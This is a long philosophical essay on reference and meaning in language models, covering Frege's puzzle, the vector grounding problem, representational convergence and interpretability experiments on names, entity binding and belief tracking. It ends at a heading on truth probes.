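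A third view, from Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names*, is that models do not belong to chains of speakers. During training, internet posts supply only data about the probabilities of word sequences. Wheeler compares this to counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, where the meaning of the books doesn't matter. He still thinks a model's outputs can refer and be true, because its designers built it to produce true answers. Likewise, a thermostat that shows the right temperature displays a truth, though it has no intentions.

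Wheeler's comparison with counting seems too strong. Othello-GPT learned only from sequences of moves, but researchers could read the state of the board from its activations. Part of Wheeler's evidence is what ChatGPT replied when he asked how it works, which is weak evidence because such replies draw on published descriptions of language models, not on access to the model's own workings. Wheeler does think a model has implicitly learned a semantics, but he attributes it to the program as a whole. If he is right, researchers may find no separate part that stands for Twain.

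### The vector grounding problem

In 1990, Stevan Harnad asked how the symbols in a computer could mean anything apart from the interpretations people give them. He imagined trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more symbols. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) raises the same question about language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols.

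They distinguish five things that people have called grounding and argue that only referential grounding, which connects a representation with the thing in the world it represents, matters here. In *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, Cojocariu (2026), who thinks the problem remains unsolved, reports their reasons for setting the other four aside. For instance, some merely connect representations with one another, and some presuppose the content they were supposed to explain.

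According to Coelho Mollo and Millière, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

1. The state carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because carrying this information helped the system.

Text-trained models can meet the first condition because people who live in the world wrote the text. We too know about quarks and ancient cities only through instruments, books and other people. For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière appeal mainly to fine-tuning, the further training in which developers reward accurate answers, among other things. If training preserves a state because it helps the model correctly answer questions about where Twain lived, the state has the function of carrying information about Twain. More tentatively, they think that learning to predict text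 may sometimes be enough, especially in a domain with strict rules, such as a board game.

Unlike Koch and Green, Coelho Mollo and Millière are directly concerned with internal states. They hold that having a camera or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to refer. A model that takes in images may represent only patterns of pixels, unless its training selected states for carrying information about the things in the images.

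Fine-tuning often rewards answers that people *judge* to be accurate, which makes it hard to say exactly what a state represents. The state could track where Twain lived or what well-informed people would say about where he lived, and training would reward both in nearly the same way. When the raters are mistaken, training favours the second. This is less of a threat to reference, because what people say about Twain is still about Twain.

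Frege's puzzle can arise even if a model meets both conditions. Suppose one of its states carries information about Twain because of texts that call him "Twain", and another because of texts that call him "Clemens". Training might have preserved each state because that state helped the model answer accurately. Both states would then refer to the same man, so any difference between them would have to come from something other than reference.

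### Meaning without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for the flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." It is a cricket bat, and everyone else can see this and assumes she means the cricket bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is nevertheless false, because she meant the animal.

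They do not require anyone to think consciously about meanings. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the sports equipment, and her intention consists roughly in the first concept explaining her choice of words. They argue that models lack even this. A model turns the letters of "bat" into the same vector whichever kind of bat the text is about. A network of the same design could also process proteins or brain scans, and one could not tell from its vectors whether they encoded language.

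Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about "bat" holds only for the vector the model starts with. Later layers combine this vector with information from the surrounding words, so the model's activations for "bat" in a text about caves differ from those in a text about cricket. These activations also help cause the model's next words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the activations encode only statistical relations between pieces of text, but the vector grounding problem is the question of whether that is true.

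Hattiangadi and Schoubye's most interesting argument against the view that a language model's outputs are meaningful concerns an imaginary language, English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If a community's texts in English\* had exactly the same statistical properties as our texts in English, a model trained on them would plausibly end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as a model trained on ours. They conclude that a model's outputs are not sensitive to what its training text means. They therefore reject the comparison between a language model and a photocopier, which they agree can preserve the meaning of what it copies.

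A follower of Putnam would say that the two models, like Fred and his duplicate on Putnam's imaginary planet, could be alike inside and still represent different things, because their training texts came from different communities. The case therefore shows that nobody could tell what a model's states refer to from its weights and activations alone, but it doesn't show that either model lacks reference.

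It is also more plausible that words require intentions to have meaning than that internal states do. Perhaps Sita's word "bat" gets its meaning from her concept, but her concept cannot get its meaning from an intention to use it in a certain way, because we would then need another concept to explain that intention. So a model's activations could have content even if its outputs had no literal meaning.

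### Positions in a state space

If internal states refer, two of them can share a referent even if they are very different vehicles. But Russellian contents also include properties, and Fregeans want people to share senses as well as referents, so a test of whether states of different networks share a content would be useful. In the 1980s, Paul Churchland proposed that a state's content is its position in a space of possible activations, a view philosophers call state-space semantics. A network that classifies colours might put orange between red and yellow, and a state would represent orange because of its position relative to the states for other colours.

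Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two positions are comparable only if the spaces have the same dimensions. If the dimensions are units, a network with two units and a network with three have no positions in common. Even in two networks of the same size, the first unit may respond to brightness in one and to redness in the other. Churchland could instead identify each dimension by what it represents, but he would then need to know when two dimensions have the same content, which is the question his theory was meant to answer. Vehicle theorists face much the same problem that Aydede raised for Fodor's own symbols.

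Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell published an answer in 2000. They compared distances between points within each network, so they never had to match the units of one network with those of another. Suppose three networks produce these activations for texts about Twain, Orwell and Venus:

- Network A, with two units: Twain (0, 0), Orwell (3, 0), Venus (0, 4)
- Network B, with three units: Twain (1, 1, 1), Orwell (1, 1, 7), Venus (1, 9, 1)
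- Network C, with two units: Twain (4, 0), Orwell (0, 3), Venus (0, 0)

The distances between the points are:

| Pair | Network A | Network B | Network C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Twain and Orwell | 3 | 6 | 5 |
| Twain and Venus | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Orwell and Venus | 5 | 10 | 3 |

To correlate two columns, we first subtract each column's average from its entries. This gives −1, 0, 1 for A and −2, 0, 2 for B. We then multiply the matching entries, add the results, and divide by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares:

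*r*(A, B) = ((−1 × −2) + (0 × 0) + (1 × 2)) / √(2 × 8) = 4/4 = 1

The distances between items in network A correlate perfectly with those in network B, although the networks have different numbers of units. A and C both have two units, but their distances have a correlation of −1. In A and B, the two writers are closest together, whereas in C, Orwell is closer to Venus than to Twain. With only three distances, a high correlation could easily be an accident. A hundred items would give 4,950 distances to compare, so an accident would be less likely.

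Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They gave the networks the samples in four numerical encodings and varied the number of units in the layer between input and output. They measured the distances between that layer's activations for different samples. The distances in one network correlated strongly with those in another, even when the two networks had received different encodings or had different numbers of units.

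This answers the objection about dimensions. But it gives degrees of similarity, so we still have to decide how similar two arrangements must be for their points to share a content. Fodor and Lepore doubted that we can make sense of similar contents without first knowing what it is for contents to be the same.

The method also requires us to know which points to compare. Laakso and Cottrell knew this because they gave every network the same colour samples. We could not always work it out from the distances alone. For instance, if Orwell and Venus were equally far from Twain, exchanging them would leave every distance unchanged. Bob's two Chomskys raised a similar problem for theories that identify concepts by their roles.

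### Do large models converge?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, apply a similar method to large models. They report that different networks are coming to represent data more similarly, and that this is true even between vision and language models as both get larger. They suggest that the models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which they compare to Plato's idea of an ideal reality.

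The paper compares a vision model with a language model by giving pictures to one and their captions to the other, then checking which items lie closest to each item in each model's activation space. The two models agree closely if a picture's nearest neighbours are mostly the pictures whose captions are the nearest neighbours of its own caption. The highest agreement was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. The paper asks whether this means strong agreement with a lot of noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

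A 2025 experiment by Rishi Jha and colleagues offered further support. They used models that turn a whole text into a single vector, and trained a translator to convert one model's vectors into another's. The translator never received both models' vectors for the same text, so it had to rely on the structure of the two spaces. Its output was still close to the second model's own vectors for the same texts. This suggests that for large sets of texts, the structure has few symmetries of the kind that made Orwell and Venus interchangeable.

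Other researchers doubt how general the convergence is. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the finding that better models are more alike holds only when researchers measure overlap between nearest neighbours. Two models could both place Orwell among Twain's nearest neighbours but place the two writers at different distances from Venus. Gröger and colleagues (2026) challenge the hypothesis on technical grounds in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) takes their results to suggest that part of the apparent agreement may come from chance correlations, which larger models leave more room for.

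Even if models become more alike, it is unclear what they would be converging on. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models arrange their representations in similar ways but rejects Huh and colleagues' Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe the world as a series of events with certain probabilities. But a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations could not come to resemble it. They might reply that representations can converge by becoming more accurate, as maps of the same coastline do. But accurate maps can still differ in projection and scale, so greater accuracy would not by itself explain why the models' arrangements are alike.

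### One concept in several languages

Comparisons are easier within a single model, because all its activations lie in the same space. In Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that was active for pictures of the bridge and for texts about it in several languages.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a sentence asking for the opposite of "small". They gave it the sentence in English, French and Chinese. Some of the active features depended on the language, but features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three. When they replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", the model produced words for "cold" in each language. They also found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in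 a smaller model.

The intervention is better evidence of shared content than matching activity alone, because the same change had corresponding effects in all three languages. In one respect, the model differs from Kripke's Pierre, who has separate beliefs about "Londres" and "London" because he doesn't realize that they name the same city. If a model used one feature for both names and had no other features that distinguished them, it could not make this mistake. But people use "small" and "petit" as translations of each other, so an experiment with these words doesn't show how the model treats two names that a speaker might not connect. Sharing a feature also doesn't guarantee that the model will give consistent answers in different languages.

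### What similar geometry can show

Similar geometry does not by itself establish shared reference. Models trained on English and English\* would have exactly the same geometry, but an externalist would say that their states refer to different things. Conversely, a model trained on ancient astronomy and one trained on modern astronomy might both refer to Venus, even if their representations of it have very different neighbors.

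*The Concept of Representation in ML* makes a related point using what philosophers call the disjunction problem. Suppose a state is active both when a picture shows a dog and when it shows a fox at dusk. The state could represent dogs and be mistaken about the foxes, or it could represent dogs-or-foxes-at-dusk and be right in both cases. Measuring what the state varies with cannot settle what it represents, and finding the same pattern in a second model does not settle the question for either model. The paper suggests instead studying how systems use their representations in tasks.

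Geometry is better evidence of shared inferential role than of shared reference, provided that later layers process nearby points similarly. Researchers could test for shared role between models by translating an activation from one model into the space of another and running the second model from there. If the second model then produced the same conclusions as the first, the two states would have similar roles, whatever they referred to. Lindsey and colleagues' intervention provides evidence of this kind within a single model.

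A sceptic may say that the models share only statistics. Huh and colleagues give this a precise form, in which the ideal model reproduces how much more often two events occur together than they would by chance. The measure for events *a* and *b* is their pointwise mutual information:

PMI(*a*, *b*) = log (P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) × P(*b*)))

Suppose one text in a thousand mentions Twain, one in a thousand mentions Missouri, and one in ten thousand mentions both. If the mentions were independent, only one in a million would mention both, so the two names occur together a hundred times as often as they would by chance. Their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 100, or about 4.6 with natural logarithms.

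The difference between the statistics of events in the world and the statistics of words in a text matters for Frege's puzzle. Whatever happens to Twain happens to Clemens, so a model that represented only the statistics of events would have no use for two representations of him. In texts, however, the name "Twain" presumably occurs more often near the titles of novels, and "Clemens" near the names of relatives. Keeping the names apart therefore helps a language model predict the next word, which gives it a use for two representations.

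## How language models handle names, entities and reported beliefs

Researchers can test whether a language model connects the names "Twain" and "Clemens" by teaching it a fact under one name and asking about it under the other. Here, saying that a model knows something means only that it reliably gives the right answer, which leaves open whether models have beliefs of their own.

### A Frege test for a model

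Real names make poor test material, because it is hard to know what a model's training texts said about Twain. Suppose instead that researchers invent a novelist, Ada Marsh, who publishes as Leo Finch. They could proceed as follows:

1. They train a model on texts saying that Ada Marsh keeps bees and, in separate texts, that Marsh and Finch are the same person. They train a second copy only on the texts about bees.
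2. They ask what Ada Marsh keeps. A model that gets this wrong hasn't learned the fact, so its other answers tell us nothing about names.
3. They ask what Leo Finch keeps. They also ask about an unrelated invented novelist, since a model that says "bees" for every novelist would otherwise seem to pass.
4. In a fresh conversation, they ask who Leo Finch really is and what name Marsh publishes under. Asking this earlier could remind the model of the identity.
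5. They ask again what Finch keeps, this time stating the identity in the prompt.

If the model doesn't know what Finch keeps, the other answers help to explain why:

| Failure | "Who is Leo Finch?" | "What name does Marsh publish under?" | "What does Finch keep?" | Same question, with the identity in the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The identity is unknown | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
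| The identity is known but not used | right | right | wrong | right |
| Retrieval works in one direction only | wrong | right | wrong | right |

The copy that was never given the identity should show the pattern for an unknown identity. If its output is that Finch keeps bees, something else in the set-up has supplied the answer.

Like the photographer who left her camera in its bag, a model that doesn't know the identity has two ways of representing one person and no information that connects them, so its reasoning may still be sound.

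A model that can state the identity but doesn't use it is a less clear case. People also fail to combine things they know, and we don't usually call that a Frege case. But on Millikan's account, to recognise that two thoughts concern the same thing is to be disposed to use them together in inference. By that standard, a model that states "Finch is Marsh" but draws no conclusions from it hasn't accepted the identity.

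A model could pass the test with either two vehicles or one. It might keep two representations and use the identity as a premise each time, as Oedipus does on Fodor's account once he knows who Jocasta is, or it might have merged them into one, as Kamp says Thales would. Altering the activations for one name, the test that Millikan's view suggested, could distinguish the two cases.

### Edited facts

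Experiments on editing facts come fairly close to this test. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reviews a method that Meng and colleagues published in 2022. They gave a model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for the tower's name, so that the model no longer answered "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which brought "Paris" back. Certain activations in a middle layer mattered most, apart from those just before the output. Researchers can retrain that layer to make the model answer "Rome" instead. The edited model also changes its answers to related questions to fit. For example, it advises people who want to see the tower to fly to Rome.

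However, Chalmers notes that such edits are fragile. The edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", and models handle "Cheese" and "Fromage" quite separately.

The result about cheese looks like a Frege case because an edit made using one word doesn't carry over to another word for the same thing. To establish this, researchers would also have to ask the model what "fromage" means. If it translates the word correctly, it has the information that the two words are equivalent but isn't using it. The failure may also come from the editing method, which changes how one layer responds to particular words, whereas ordinary training on many texts can change the whole network. The same problem affects any test in which researchers edit a fact about a person and then ask about that person under an alias. If the fact doesn't carry over, the cause may be how they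 inserted it rather than how the model stores what it learns in ordinary training.

### Asking the same question in other words

One way to check that a model has an equivalence is to have it produce the second wording itself. Ohmer, Bruni and Hupkes (2024), in *From Form(s) to Meaning*, did this with GPT-3.5. They asked it a question, had it translate or paraphrase the question, and then asked it the new version. If *r*ᵢ is its answer to question *i* and *r*ᵢ\* its answer to the reworded question, its consistency over *n* questions is

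C = (1/*n*) × Σ *f*(*r*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ\*)

where, in the simplest case, *f* is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they don't. A model can be consistent and wrong. In one of their examples, it gives Marrakesh as its answer in both English and German, when the right answer is Rabat.

Ohmer and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 in five languages and found many inconsistencies, even for simple facts. Their follow-up analyses suggested that how well the model understood the task itself depended on the wording. They say that Frege's senses inspired the method but acknowledge using the term loosely, since two wordings can share a sense. A closer comparison is Kripke's Pierre, who calls "Londres" pretty and denies that "London" is. But Pierre could not have translated "Londres" as "London", whereas GPT-3.5 had produced the translations itself. In most of these cases, the model seems to have had the information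 that the two wordings were equivalent but failed to use it.

They tested a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, so the result is weak evidence about current models. Lindsey and colleagues found features that are shared between languages, and found more of them in a larger model. This is a reason to expect better consistency in models released since then, but it doesn't measure that consistency.

### The reversal curse

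The unfinished sentence about Rome's tower resembles a problem called the reversal curse. A model whose training texts state a fact in one order often can't retrieve it in the other. For example, it may output the correct name for someone's mother but, given the mother's name, fail to output the child's.

This is not usually a Frege case. Both sentences about the tower call it "the Eiffel Tower" and the city "Rome", so neither appears under two names. Someone learning French may likewise understand "fromage" at once when she reads it but be unable to recall the word in a shop, without supposing that fromage and cheese are different foods.

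Identities are harder to classify. Suppose a model trained on the sentence "Ada Marsh publishes as Leo Finch" can then output Marsh's pen name but can't identify Finch. For a person, "Marsh is Finch" and "Finch is Marsh" express more or less the same belief. The model seems to have only a one-way association from Marsh's name to Finch's.

This could also spoil the Frege test. To work out what Finch keeps, the model has to get from Finch to Marsh, which it can't do. Researchers who asked only for Marsh's pen name would wrongly conclude that the model knew the identity and failed to use it. They should therefore ask about the identity in both directions, and the training texts should state it in both orders.

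The reversal curse mainly affects facts that training has stored in the weights. Direction is less of an obstacle when the fact is in the prompt. After reading "Pete loves jam and Ann loves pie", models can answer both "What does Ann love?" and "Who loves pie?" *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) explains why the second question is harder. These models use an operation called attention to fetch information from other words, but only from earlier in the text. When the model processes "Ann", it hasn't yet reached "pie", so the activations for "Ann" can't include the information that she loves it. The model therefore uses a different way to find her name.

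Even stating identities in both orders may not be enough. In *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022), Wu, Merrill and colleagues trained small language models on logical formulas built from T (true) and F (false). Each line of training text joined two formulas with the same truth-value, such as (T ∧ F) = (F ∨ F). They then trained a probe to tell from a model's activations whether two new formulas had the same truth-value, a task on which guessing would be right half the time.

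| Lines in the training text | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| *a* = *b* | 50.5% |
| *a* = *b* and *b* = *a* | 50.3% |
| *a* = *b*, *a* = *a* and *b* = *b* | 92.7% |
| All of these | 98.8% |

Adding only the reversed lines made no difference. Adding lines that equate a formula with itself helped most. Frege's puzzle begins with the observation that *a* = *a* is uninformative. Such a line gives a model no information about the formula *a* either, but it may be what a model needs to learn what the equals sign means.

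### Substitution in belief reports

A model that connects "Superman" with "Clark Kent" also has to account for the fact that many people would refuse to swap the names when reporting what Lois believes.

Wu and colleagues suspected that models would do badly at this, because models did worse in their artificial language when a symbol's meaning depended on its surroundings. When they changed the language's rules so that a negated T or F could reverse the meaning of the same symbol elsewhere in the formula, the probe's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 79.9%.

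They then tested two models on pairs of English sentences. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" count as equivalent. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" do not, because she may not know that they are the same person. They kept only the identities that the model completed correctly when prompted, since a Frege test needs this kind of separate check.

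On these simple pairs, a probe was right every time, but it could have managed this by looking for verbs such as "wants". So Wu and colleagues combined the two kinds of sentence:

- He speaks Lao and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin.
- He speaks the official language of Laos and she wants to meet Yuri Gagarin.

These two sentences are equivalent because the substitution is in the part about speaking. If "the first person in space" replaces "Yuri Gagarin" instead, the sentences are not equivalent. Accuracy was now 50.4% for GPT-2-XL and 51.0% for BERT-large, no better than guessing. For GPT-2-XL, the probe classified most pairs as equivalent, so it got 85.3% of the equivalent pairs right but only 15.5% of the others.

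This evidence is weaker than it seems. One probe can fail where another would succeed, and both models are very small by current standards, with 1.5 billion and 340 million parameters. The test also pairs a name with a description, to avoid the theoretical difficulties that pairs of names raise. A Russellian can accept that "the first person in space" and "Yuri Gagarin" contribute different things to content, because the description introduces the properties of being first and being in space. The disputed cases involve two names, like "Twain" and "Clemens". The test concerns what English reports mean, so even a perfect score would not show whether the model itself has two ways of representing Gagarin.

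### Binding identifiers

To answer questions about a text, a model has to keep track of which information belongs to whom. Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied this with short texts in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. In one text, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model should answer "Bangkok" when asked which city Bob lives in. It can't have learned in training where Bob lives, because Bob is just a name in the prompt, so its activations must somehow link Bob with Thailand.

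Feng and Steinhardt propose that the model adds a binding identifier to the activations for each name and each country. Names and countries that belong together get matching identifiers. In simplified form:

- Alice: *f*(Alice) + *b*(0)
- France: *g*(France) + *c*(0)
- Bob: *f*(Bob) + *b*(1)
- Thailand: *g*(Thailand) + *c*(1)

Here *f* and *g* give the part of the activations that depends on the word, while *b* and *c* give the identifiers, which depend only on whether the pair comes first or second. To answer a question about Bob, the model searches for the country whose identifier matches his.

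Researchers can test this by exchanging identifiers and leaving the words alone. By averaging over many texts, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference *c*(1) − *c*(0). They added it to the activations for France and subtracted it from those for Thailand, which should link Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. They also tried the same exchange on the names, and on both at once. The table gives the proportion of answers that were correct according to the original text, after an adjustment for the model's general preference for some answers:

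| Question about | No change | Countries' identifiers exchanged | Names' identifiers exchanged | Both exchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The first person | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| The second person | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Exchanging either set of identifiers alone almost always produced the wrong answer, and exchanging both restored the right one. This is hard to explain if the exchanges merely damaged the activations, because a second exchange would then have lowered accuracy further. Adding random vectors instead left accuracy at 0.97 or above.

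They found such identifiers in every sufficiently large model of the two families they studied. Identifiers taken from one task also worked in others, though the models used a different method for one question-answering task.

Later researchers built a probe on this work. As Chalmers describes it, one classifier picks out the names in a text, another picks out the countries, and a third matches the names to the countries. The output is a list of propositions such as LivesIn(Greg, Italy), so researchers don't have to train a separate probe for each proposition. But because the list identifies people by name, if Greg appeared in a text under two names, the probe could presumably list LivesIn twice for what a Russellian would regard as one proposition.

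### Looking someone up by name

Feng and Steinhardt's texts contained only a few people. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on longer lists. They distinguish three kinds of information that a model might use to find an answer, and separate them with a pair of texts:

- *Original:* Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
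- *Altered:* Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

The researchers run the model on both the original and the altered text, then copy the activations at the end of the altered text into the run on the original. If these activations carry the information that the answer is in the second pair, the model will answer "jam". If they carry the name "Ann", it will answer "ale", which is what Ann loves in the original. If they point directly to the word "pie", it will answer "pie".

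When the list had twenty groups of words, models relied on position to retrieve answers from groups at the beginning and end. For groups in the middle, position alone accounted for only about 20% of the answers, and the name and the direct pointer mattered more. Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined all three to predict the model's next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

This matters for Frege's puzzle because a search for one of a person's names can miss information given under another. Suppose a long prompt says in one place that Ada Marsh keeps bees and in another that she publishes as Leo Finch. A model that searches for "Leo Finch" won't find the statement about beekeeping unless something else connects the names. "Marsh" and "Finch" may share a binding identifier once the model has read that they are the same person. Researchers could test this by swapping the identifier attached to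 "Finch" and checking whether answers about Marsh also change.

### Are these discourse referents?

Paperno (2026), in the talk slides *Frege in the (Residual) Stream*, calls binding identifiers discourse referents in vector space. These identifiers have something in common with Kamp's markers for individuals. A binding identifier links a person with what the text says about them, but is neither a word nor a position in the text. It could have been paired with any other name, just as Kamp's marker b could have stood for someone other than Bill.

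The exchange of identifiers shows only that models can track which of two people goes with which of two countries. Kamp's markers must also collect new conditions as the text goes on, and they appear in the structure for a conditional such as "If Bill owns a donkey, he beats it", which doesn't imply that any donkey exists.

Some evidence also suggests that models don't maintain a single, up-to-date record of a text. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) describes probes trained on texts about boxes whose contents change. In Llama-3.1-70B, the activations at the end of the text did not consistently encode what was in every box. In *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021), Belinda Li and colleagues could read the later state of a beaker from the activations for the words that first described it. This need not conflict with the Llama result,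 because they used models in which a word's activations can depend on later words. In a model such as Llama, a word's activations depend only on that word and the ones before it, so the activations for the words that introduce a box can't record what happens to it afterwards.

These results do not rule out discourse referents altogether, since a model could store information about a box in several places and combine it when asked about the box. But in Kamp's theory, a reader builds a structure that gives the truth conditions of the text so far, and these probes found no such structure in one place.

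### Position and role

Paperno goes further and finds both reference and sense inside models. His main evidence is an experiment in *Who Is Left of Whom?* (2026), in which Song, Paperno and Gatt asked models that can process images whether, for example, a blue square was to the left or right of a green triangle. In such a question, one object is the one to locate and the other is the landmark. The right answer changes if the square and triangle exchange either their positions in the scene or their roles in the question.

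Models that do well on single questions often fail to answer both questions correctly when a pair differs by an exchange of roles or positions. One model answered 88.85% of single questions about photographs correctly, but got both questions right in only 81.03% of pairs with exchanged roles and 78.31% of pairs with exchanged positions.

Song and colleagues then looked for position and role in the activations. To isolate position, they took the activations for each object's name and subtracted the average for all objects with the same description, such as "red circle". They averaged the remainders for all objects in the same position, which gave one vector for the left, another for the right, and so on. Using these vectors, they could alter a model's activations as if two objects had swapped positions, without changing the scene or the question.

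The table shows how often this changed the model's preferred answer in the layer where the effect was strongest. They tested each model with images and with written descriptions of the scenes, and also gave the descriptions to the language model that each model was built on.

| Input | LLaVA | InternVL | Pixtral |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image | 75.0% | 93.8% | 87.5% |
| Description | 53.6% | 87.0% | 82.3% |
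| Description, original language model | 47.4% | 65.1% | 46.4% |

Random vectors and vectors for the wrong axis had much weaker effects.

To isolate role, Song and colleagues compared a model's activations for an object when it was the one to locate and when it was the landmark. They averaged over two phrasings of the question to rule out an effect of word order, and found a fairly stable direction. Pushing the activations against this direction made models less inclined to give the right answer. Pushing along it made them more consistent when the objects exchanged roles, even on photographs, though the direction had been found using simple drawings. Pixtral, for example, went from 57.8% to 65.7% on written descriptions. So position and role are at least partly separate inside these models, though the experiments covered only four spatial relations and three fairly small models.

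Paperno suggests that the position vector behaves like a property of the referent, because it changes when the world changes but not when only the description changes. The role direction behaves like a component of sense, because it changes with the description even when the world stays the same.

The difficulty is that exchanging the roles changes the right answer. "The square is to the left of the triangle" is true of the scene and "The triangle is to the left of the square" is false, whereas "Hesperus is in the sky" and "Phosphorus is in the sky" must have the same truth value. The sentences about shapes are more like "Jason loves Patty" and "Patty loves Jason", which a Russellian can easily tell apart because they put the same people in different places in the relation. The role direction is good evidence that models represent which thing occupies which place in a relation, but any account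 of content needs this, whether or not it includes senses.

Paperno could point out that the two *correct* answers do describe the same arrangement. If the square is to the left of the triangle, the triangle is to the right of the square. These sentences give the shapes different roles but have the same truth conditions, which makes them more like a Frege pair. But anyone who understands "left" and "right" can see immediately that they are either both true or both false, so by Frege's own test they have the same content. A model that accepts one and rejects the other has made a mistake, whereas the photographer has not.

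It is also unclear why position should belong with reference. "The star that appears in the evening sky" and "the star that appears in the morning sky" are standard examples of different senses, and they differ in when and where to look for the star. The position vector could equally be part of how a model picks out the square, as the thing on the left.

Another experiment Paperno proposes might be a better test. A model has to describe a red circle that stays in the same place. Only a third object changes, so sometimes "the circle" is enough to identify the target and sometimes the model needs "the red circle". Researchers could then look for differences in activations that go with the choice of description. This would separate two ways of describing one thing, but it would not be a Frege case unless the model could also fail to represent both descriptions as fitting the same circle.

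### Anna's blue cup

In a text such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", the model has to keep two colours for one cup. It should answer "blue" when asked what colour Anna thinks the cup is, and "red" when asked what colour it actually is. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) examines how models with 7 and 14 billion parameters do this.

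Steele and colleagues looked for a small set of directions in the model's activations that controls its answer. Copying the activations along these directions from a text in which Anna believes the cup is red to one in which she believes it is blue should change the model's answer about her belief to red. They call these directions a value slot. The directions they found for questions about Anna's belief also worked for questions about the real colour, and vice versa, with 87% to 95% of the effect they had on the original type of question. So this slot seems to hold a colour without a label for whether it is the real colour or the one Anna believes the cup to be.

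The model's activations at the end of the question distinguished belief from reality. Steele and colleagues copied activations there from a text about another object in a third colour. If the copied activations carried a colour, the model would have named the third colour. Instead, in every case, its answer switched between the cup's real colour and the colour Anna believed it to be. Steele and colleagues call the directions responsible for this switch a router. There is one router for belief and another for reality, and neither substitutes well for the other.

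This kind of search can find directions that change a model's answers when researchers intervene on them but play no part in ordinary runs. To check whether this was true of the router, the researchers removed it from ordinary runs without copying anything in. In OLMo-2-7B, correct answers about the character's belief fell from 96% to 0%, and correct answers about reality fell from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

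The model may still label the colours. In another model, a probe on the activations for a colour word identified with perfect accuracy whether the word came from the part about belief or the part about reality, but the directions that control the colour in the answer don't depend on this information. In Kamp's descriptions of mental states, each structure carries a label such as BELIEF. A model may have something like these labels and still select between the colours only when it processes the question.

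Models can also infer a belief that the text doesn't state. For example, a story might say that Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only Anna painting. When Steele and colleagues changed which painter Carol saw, the model's answer about what she thinks changed in about 99% of cases. Several models with 3 billion parameters could not do this reliably, often because the colour that came last influenced their answers. Wu and colleagues' models were smaller still, so their result on belief reports may reflect the size of those models more than language models in general.

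A wrong answer may not mean that a model lacks the information. On their paper's summary page, Steele and colleagues report results for harder questions, about what one person thinks another person thinks. The base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, answered 9% of them correctly, while the instruction-tuned version answered 94% correctly. But when a prompt led the base version through the reasoning, it was right every time.

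These texts always call the cup "the cup", so they don't test substitution. Suppose we add that the cup is Ben's birthday present and that Anna doesn't know this. English speakers may disagree about whether she thinks that Ben's present is blue, so it would be better to ask what she will do. If she saw the cup in the cupboard and somebody asks her to fetch Ben's present, a model that keeps track of how she thinks of the cup should not predict that she will go straight to the cupboard.

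## Attributing beliefs to language models

A model can answer correctly that Anna thinks the cup is blue without having any beliefs of its own. Anyone who says that the model itself believes something, such as that Twain has died, has three questions to answer:

- Which state of the model is the vehicle of the belief?
- What is the content of that state?
- What makes the state a belief and not a mere record?

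The sentence "Twain has died" in an encyclopedia is a vehicle with content, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes that Twain has died. *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann 2023) discusses Murray Shanahan's argument that the same is true of language models. According to Shanahan, a model only works out which words are likely to follow other words, and we can say it contains knowledge only in the sense that Wikipedia does.

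Levinstein and Herrmann think this argument wrongly infers how a system works from what its task is. Natural selection favoured creatures that reproduced, yet humans track the truth about many things. Tracking the truth might likewise help a model predict text, and whether any model tracks it is largely an empirical question.

Chalmers distinguishes beliefs, which a system has all the time, from judgements, which are active at a particular moment. In a neural network, the weights would encode the beliefs and the activations the judgements. Researchers who use probes to look for beliefs read activations, so at best they detect judgements.

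### Truth probes and the word "not"

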